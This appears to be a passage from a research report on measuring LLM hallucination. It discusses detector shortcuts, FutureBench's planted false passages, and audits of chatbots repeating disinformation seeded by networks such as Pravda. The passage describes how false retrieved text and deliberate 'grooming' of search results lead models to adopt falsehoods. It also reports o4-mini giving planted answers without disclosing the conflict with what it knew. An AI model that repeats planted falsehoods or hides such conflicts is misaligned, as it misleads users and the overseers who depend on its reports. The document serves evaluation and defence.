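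A false passage would cause the opposite mistake. Another question asked what percentage of American adults had received the latest COVID-19 vaccine, and the figure in the evidence was 19%. If a misprint had changed this to 91%, a model that copied it would have repeated a false figure, but its answer would still count as grounded under the judge's rules. A detector trained on such labels learns to accept faithful copies even when the passage is false.

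Fonseca and colleagues compared the labels of the judge, GLM-5.1, with those of a human annotator on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 173, or 86.5%. The annotator considered 20 of the 100 answers labelled as hallucinated to be grounded, and 7 of the 100 labelled as grounded to be hallucinated. In half of the sample, the judge disagreed with a cruder method based on overlapping words and meanings. These were probably harder cases than average, so one cannot apply the error rate to the whole dataset. The annotator saw the same evidence as the judge, so the comparison mainly tested whether GLM-5.1 recognised support. It could not reveal false evidence or show where an unsupported answer came from.

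Labeling truth and support by the passage separately would solve part of the problem. Gemma's answer "Greta Gerwig" would be labeled true but unsupported, and the copied 91% would be labeled false but supported. An answer labeled false and unsupported could still repeat something from the training data, so the labels would not show that the model fabricated it.

### Scores that come from the test condition

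InnerExpert's scores pool answers with and without evidence, so a detector could do well just by working out which kind of prompt the model had received. The label counts for its training questions show how well:

| Model and condition | Hallucinated | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no evidence | 1,980 | 338 |
| Gemma, with evidence | 309 | 2,009 |
| OLMoE, no evidence | 2,312 | 6 |
| OLMoE, with evidence | 1,535 | 783 |

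Suppose a detector knows nothing except whether the model had evidence, and treats every answer without it as suspicious. Its AUROC is the average of two shares: the hallucinated answers that came without evidence, and the grounded answers that came with it. Fonseca and colleagues do not report this baseline, and the calculation is not theirs, but their counts give:

Gemma: ½ × (1,980/2,289 + 2,009/2,347) = ½ × (0.865 + 0.856) ≈ 0.86

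OLMoE: ½ × (2,312/3,847 + 783/789) = ½ × (0.601 + 0.992) ≈ 0.80

The published totals for the 2026 test questions do not separate the two conditions, but they do limit how high this baseline could score. Each model gave 365 answers with evidence and 365 without. If all the answers without evidence were hallucinated, the baseline would score 0.96 for Gemma, where InnerExpert scored 0.94, and 0.79 for OLMoE, where InnerExpert scored 0.93. So the condition could account for nearly all of the result for Gemma, but not for OLMoE. Even if InnerExpert had separated OLMoE's two conditions perfectly, it would have needed an AUROC of about 0.83 among the answers with evidence to reach 0.93 overall.

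That is a real achievement, but detecting fabrication about unseen events is a different task. OLMoE often failed to follow the passage it was given, and InnerExpert seems able to recognise some of these failures. It is almost impossible to use OLMoE to test whether InnerExpert can tell an invented answer from a correct one when the model has no evidence, because OLMoE gave only six correct answers of that kind, so each would determine a sixth of the AUROC. Gemma gave 338, which would be enough for a separate score once someone removed the refusals.

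The same problem may explain InnerExpert's surprising AUROC of 0.974 for Gemma on TruthfulQA. The paper's description of the experiment mentions only answers generated without evidence for this dataset, but its statistics list 199 answers without evidence and 200 with it. An appendix explains that the evidence was the dataset's reference answer, so Gemma appears to have seen the right answer in about half of the cases. With 194 hallucinated and 205 grounded answers, a detector that recognized only whether Gemma had been given evidence could score as much as 0.988, so the high score is weak evidence that InnerExpert detects misconceptions.

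A detector can pick up the condition without access to the prompt. InnerExpert uses the model's attention and hidden states, which change when the prompt contains a passage. Answer length may also help. In the published examples, Gemma often replied with only a few words, such as "19%" or "Queen Mary 2", when it had evidence, and with a sentence or more when it did not. InnerExpert gives an answer the score of its most suspicious token, so a longer answer has more chances of a high score.

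Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found the same kind of shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. Human annotators had labelled 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions as hallucinated, but about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else scored 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal signals, scored 0.73 or 0.75 depending on the version.

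On the separate tasks, the first version of ReDeEP did much worse, scoring 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for descriptions. Its overall score was higher than any of these because it also got credit for ranking descriptions above the other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues confirmed that this information was available inside the model by showing that a simple classifier could detect from the hidden states, without a single ranking error, whether the prompt contained structured data.

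The detectors then failed on new data. A logistic regression on Llama 2's hidden states scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but only 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD. ReDeEP scored 0.52 in the same test, and the other detectors they tried were also close to guessing. This fits the earlier results for probes trained only on TruthfulQA.

InnerExpert's high AUROCs on four datasets it had not trained on may not be an exception. According to the published statistics, all four contained equal or almost equal numbers of answers with and without evidence. If the detector had learned to tell these two kinds of answer apart, that skill would have carried over along with anything it had learned about hallucination.

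For Gemma, InnerExpert's threshold did not carry over from the 2026 news questions to NQ-Open. The F1 score depends on the threshold because it combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 for the XGBoost version fell from 0.80 on the news questions to 0.41 on NQ-Open, even though its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.87. F1 for a version based on a small neural network fell only from 0.88 to 0.78. A developer who had chosen the XGBoost version for its AUROC would have needed labelled answers from the new setting to find a new threshold.

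Researchers can guard against these shortcuts by reporting the score of a detector given only the condition, and separate results for answers with and without evidence. They should also train detectors on one dataset and test them on another in which the condition does not predict the label.

### How the share of fabrication changes

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions dated after its stated cutoff and supplies no text. We assume that the true origin of every answer is known. The first column gives this model's results, and the next two give the results of a more cautious model and a bolder one on the same questions. The last column gives the first model's results after the evaluator removes 300 questions that fall too close to the cutoff, have an earlier answer or concern a long-running story.

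| Outcome | First model | Cautious model | Bold model | First model, 700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 400 | 900 | 50 | 340 |
| Correct | 100 | 30 | 130 | 50 |
| Stale | 120 | 40 | 150 | 20 |
| Propagated | 60 | 15 | 70 | 20 |
| Fabricated | 320 | 15 | 600 | 270 |
| Fabricated, as a share of wrong answers | 64% | 21% | 73% | 87% |

The first model gives 500 wrong answers, of which 320 are fabrications. An evaluator who assumed that all 500 were fabrications would overstate the number by more than half. If the judge also labelled 20 correct answers as hallucinated because the evidence lacked a name, the estimate would rise to 520.

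The cautious model fabricates only 15 answers, far fewer than the others, and most of its errors are stale or propagated, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether a detector catches fabrication, even though all the questions concern recent events. Removing the 300 unsuitable questions makes the first model's results much more suitable for this test, because it removes 140 of the 180 stale and propagated answers but only 50 of the fabrications.

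These differences would also change a detector's score. Suppose a detector ranks a fabrication as more suspicious than a correct answer nine times in ten, but does no better than chance when the error is stale or propagated. Its AUROC would be 0.76 for the first model, 0.59 for the cautious one, 0.79 for the bold one and 0.85 on the 700 selected questions, even though it is equally good at catching fabrications in all four cases.

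In a real test, the evaluator could count the refusals and correct answers and find most of the stale answers by comparing them with earlier facts. Separating propagated from fabricated answers would require evidence about the training data. Without it, the evaluator could only set an upper limit on the share of wrong answers that are fabricated. For the first model, 380 of the 500 wrong answers are not stale, so the limit is 76%, while the true share is 64%. On the 700 selected questions, the limit is 94% and the true share is 87%, so careful selection narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to about 6.

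## False passages in retrieved text

The argument from timing works only if the model receives no text about the event. A chatbot that searches the web may find a false report published an hour earlier. If it then gives a wrong answer about yesterday's news, it may have invented the answer or copied it accurately from the report, and the date of the event no longer shows which.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, show how often the choice of document matters. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six search-connected chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC articles. All the models' knowledge cutoffs came before the test. Turning off search for the US and Canadian questions lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, so the chatbots took much of their information from what they retrieved.

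Three language models sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. They classed 490 (32.7%) as "source divergence", meaning the chatbot had found a relevant source whose details differed from the BBC's. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English maritime reports gave 10–12%. Chatbots that found the English reports repeated the higher figure.

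Not all of these errors are propagation. The English figure may be correct for another year or another definition, in which case the chatbot repeated a true statement that did not match the answer key. The category also includes answers in which a chatbot could not find a speaker's words and reconstructed them from general knowledge, which is closer to fabrication. The 32.7% figure is rough, since the three judges all agreed on only 54.5% of all 1,497 errors. But an evaluator who called every error a fabrication because the events were recent would clearly be wrong about many of them.

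### Planting a known false answer

An evaluator who writes the false document can observe copying directly. Lai and Huang (2026) do this in *FutureBench* for 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of the questions, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the stated cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the stated cutoffs of all six models in the study. One of the six, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a stated cutoff of October 2024 but was trained on some public data from November.

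The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a passage, and tell it to abstain if it does not know. This is the no-context probe. A question counts as "known" for that model if the answer is correct, and as "unknown" otherwise.
2. Have another model, Gemini 3 Flash, write three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient passage leaves the question open.
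3. Ask the question again with each passage, using several different prompts.
4. Have a language model give each answer one of four labels.

Software checks that the false passage contains the planted answer and not the correct one. Every prompt comes with the same false passage, so a difference in results between prompts cannot be due to one passage being more persuasive than another.

One question asks whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, and the false passage names Julian Castro.

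| Answer after reading the false passage | Label | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| "Julian Castro" | Adopts the planted claim | The passage |
| "Xavier Becerra" | Correct | The training data |
| The model declines to answer | Abstains | None |
| Any other name | Other error | Unknown |

The first label is strong evidence of propagation, though a model could also have guessed the planted answer, which was chosen to be plausible. The no-context probe could measure how often this happens, but Lai and Huang report only the probe's accuracy, not how many of its wrong answers matched the planted one. Such guesses probably explain little of the result, because many of the questions ask for a specific name or date and some models adopted more than 90% of the planted answers.

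"Other error" is much weaker evidence of fabrication. The model could be repeating a false claim from its training data, giving an answer that used to be true, or picking up the wrong detail from the passage. For example, an earlier benchmark, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When a document gave a false figure of 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the document gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. That last answer is false and does not come from the document, so FutureBench would count it as an "other error". GPT-4o may have learned the figure from an older guideline or from advice about a different use of the drug, or it may have made it up.

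The label "other error" is also the hardest for judges to apply. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and labelled the answers. When GPT-5.1 checked 50 answers that Gemini had labelled "other error", it agreed on 40 and classed seven as correct and three as adopting the planted claim. Agreement on the other labels was 90 to 100%. No human checked the disagreements.

The insufficient passages may be a better test of fabrication. On questions about events after its cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini abstained 27% of the time when the passage lacked the answer. It had answered 4.8% of these questions correctly without a passage. If the insufficient passage was no help, about 68% of its replies were wrong, and those wrong answers could not have come from the passage or from reports of the event in its training data. Claude 3.7 abstained 81% of the time, so it could have invented an answer at most 19% of the time.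 These are only estimates, because some of the questions ask for older facts, such as which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

### How often models copy

Lai and Huang's baseline prompt tells the model that the passage may be incorrect. If the passage contradicts what the model knows, the model should give the answer it believes is right. These are the results for events after the cutoff:

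| Model | Correct without a passage | Adopted the planted answer | Correct with the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.0% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 71.6% | 71.6% |

The models responded to true and false passages in much the same way. Four of the six gave the planted answer from a false passage more often than they gave the correct answer from a true one. This is less serious than it seems, because the passages name no source and the model sees only one at a time. A person who had missed the news would probably believe a single anonymous article too.

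Models copied planted answers less often when the events were older. GPT-5.1 copied 43% of the planted answers about events before its cutoff, compared with 92% for later events, and o4-mini copied 34% compared with 81%. The other three models tested on both sets still copied about 80% of the planted answers about older events.

The two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty as well as date, but the no-context probe allows a closer comparison. Among the older questions, GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer on 33% of those it had answered correctly without a passage, and on 76% of the rest. Knowing the answer therefore seems to give a model partial protection, but DeepSeek-V3 still abandoned its correct answer for the planted one on 63% of the questions it knew.

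Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models were more likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a low probability, and less likely when the document's figure was far from the truth, as with the 300 mg dose.

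That last result matters for uncertainty-based detectors. If a model has no training data about an event and is given a false report of it, most of its samples will probably repeat the report. A false document could therefore turn an error that semantic entropy would have caught into one that it misses.

Neither study tested detectors, but FutureBench's labels would make such a test possible. A researcher could compare the falsehoods a model adopted from false passages with the correct answers it took from true ones. Every answer would then come with a passage, which would remove the shortcut that may have helped InnerExpert.

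### Asking the model to check the passage

Lai and Huang also tested a prompt called Verify, which tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, to base its answer mainly on the passage, and to abstain if the passage is unreliable. Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge first. The table gives the results for events before the cutoff. The Adversarial-Aware figures combine the study's separate results for known and unknown questions.

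| Model | Adopted: baseline | Adopted: Verify | Adopted: warning | Correct with true passage: baseline | Correct with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 53% | 77% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 64% | 83% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 92% | 66% | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 22% | 92% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 25% | 86% | 64% |

Using the Verify prompt to ask for a check made every model worse with both true and false passages. With false passages, o4-mini switched to the planted answer on 976 questions and away from it on only six. With true passages, the models gave fewer correct answers mainly because they abstained. For example, one question was which caucus Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini correctly named the America First Caucus with either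 passage. Under Verify, it answered with the invented "Freedom First Caucus" when given the false passage and declined to answer when given the true one.

A check for relevance and consistency does little against a false passage that is both. But Verify also gives the passage priority over the model's knowledge, so Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of the two instructions. On the 902 most recent questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption to about 97% in all five models tested. Verify lowered it to 79% for Llama 4 Maverick but only to 96% for o4-mini. The priority rule therefore seems to cause most of the harm, while checking helps somewhat. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much each instruction contributes.

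When Verify did reduce copying about recent events, it mostly replaced false answers with abstentions. Across all 1,802 later questions, Claude 3.7's adoption rate fell from 72% to 61%. Of the 247 answers that no longer repeated the planted claim, 243 became abstentions and four became correct. Claude 3.7's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 72% to 56%.

The warning worked much better on older events than on recent ones. For the older events, adoption fell in all five models, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. The warning also restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with planted ones. On the 902 recent questions, where Lai and Huang tested the warning only on o4-mini, adoption fell from 82% to 75%, and accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. The improvement was small, probably because a model has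 no knowledge of its own to rely on when an event was not in its training data.

When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents with each question, the models followed the false document less often. However, their overall accuracy fell, and they gave more answers that matched neither that document nor their own earlier response.

An evaluator also cannot rely on the model to report that it copied. Lai and Huang selected 31 questions about recent events that o4-mini had answered correctly both without a passage and under the baseline prompt, but incorrectly under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare this with the passage and then answer. It still gave the planted answer in 27 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

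### Benchmarks that reward opposite answers

FutureBench and ClashEval count an answer as correct if it is true. *FaithEval* (Yifei Ming and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 4,900 problems, tests whether models stay faithful to a supplied text. In its counterfactual task, the text contradicts common knowledge, and an answer is correct only if it follows the text. If a passage said that Biden nominated Castro, this rule would count "Castro" as correct, while FutureBench would count only "Becerra".

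Bang and colleagues note that models often fall back on common sense in the counterfactual task. FaithEval treats this as a failure, though it would be a good result for someone measuring propagation. Ming and colleagues also found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful. On the counterfactual questions, this could be partly because larger models are better at resisting false text.

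The right rule depends on the application. A lawyer wants to know what a contract actually says, whereas a patient wants the safe dose even if the leaflet has a misprint. A high faithfulness score is not evidence that a model will give true answers when its documents are wrong.

FaithEval's other two tasks do not create this conflict. In one, the model should say that the text lacks the answer, and in the other, it should report that the documents disagree. *Thomson* (2026), a model report that relates these skills to legal work, uses only these two tasks, with 3,900 questions. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, uses all 4,992 FaithEval questions and rewards following the counterfactual text. A model could therefore improve its aiXamine score by repeating more falsehoods, but this would not help it on Thomson's version.

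Researchers can still use counterfactual texts to find out where a model's answer came from. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes some of these texts. It also pairs each passage that answers a question with a nearly identical one that lacks the key information. If a model gives the same answer with both passages, it probably did not need the passage. If it gives the counterfactual answer only when the passage contains it, the passage is almost certainly the source. The same responses could then be scored for faithfulness or truth, if researchers publish how often each kind of answer occurred.

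### Audits of chatbots that search the web

Controlled passages show what a model does with a false document, but not how often a chatbot finds one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, has tested this since 2024. According to IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*, its analysts write three kinds of prompt about false claims in the news: neutral questions, questions that assume the claim is true, and deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation. They class each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a caution counts as misinformation. In the first audit, ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 90 of 300 responses.

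NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. Because the three classes add up to 100%, one can also work out how often the chatbots debunked the claims:

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not respond | Debunked it | Repeated, as a share of responses that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
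| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often, but they also debunked more of them, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among responses that took a position, the share that repeated the claim rose less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard blames web search and unreliable sources. That is plausible, but the chatbots had also changed in other ways, and different false claims were in the news.

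Later results are somewhat better. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The audit used only ten claims, so a few unusually difficult ones could change the rate considerably.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard. The researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions each about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and collected 180 responses. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Unlike NewsGuard's regular audits, this test had no prompts that deliberately sought misinformation, so the results are not directly comparable.

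In these audits, a chatbot that repeats a false claim is usually propagating it, because the claim already exists online. But the chatbot may have taken the claim from the user rather than a web page, since some prompts assume that the claim is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested this separately by changing a detail in questions about real news. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of 100 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. When a prompt asks for misinformation, a chatbot that complies may be following an instruction rather than making an error.

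A chatbot can also add invented details to a story it found. To tell these details from repeated ones, an auditor has to compare each statement with the page the chatbot cites. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis did this for Google's AI summaries and found that the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the others lacked citations.

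### Gaps in coverage and deliberate seeding

Researchers disagree about why chatbots find false stories. One explanation is that propagandists publish them for chatbots to pick up, a tactic called "LLM grooming". Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). These percentages are consistent with 450 responses, or three prompts per story for each chatbot. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the network was "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved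 data" of chatbots.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that the main cause is a lack of reliable coverage. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, usually while questioning or rejecting the story. Of those 34 references, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and the other 20 from prompts about very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories.

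They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for failing to separate repeated claims from claims that the chatbot had flagged as false. The last criticism may partly concern responses that repeat a story but add a caution. Their own sample of 416 responses is less informative than its size suggests, because it contains only 13 prompts and three of the four chatbots nearly always took the same position when asked again.

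In *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas describes a third study, which tested four chatbots with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The study counted citations, not false statements, and a chatbot may cite a source to reject it. Maristany de las Casas concludes that the available data cannot show whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

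The two explanations are compatible, because someone who invents a detailed story creates a subject that reliable outlets have not covered, at least at first. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a Russian influence operation, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The chatbots may have repeated this deliberate disinformation because they found no reliable report that denied it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps in coverage on purpose.

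Their finding that Pravda links appear mainly in answers to narrow questions therefore does not rule out deliberate seeding of search results. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the network has changed what models learn in training, because such a change would probably affect answers to broader questions too.

NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which finds that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. If such gaps in coverage are the main cause, publishing reliable articles should help. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on them. A chatbot may fail to find a published correction or give it too little weight.

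Either way, the chatbot is repeating a false source, so the dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for classifying the error. A clearer test would compare false stories that have equally little reliable coverage but appear on very different numbers of websites. If chatbots repeated the widely copied stories more often, blocking the websites that carry them should help even where nobody has published a correction.
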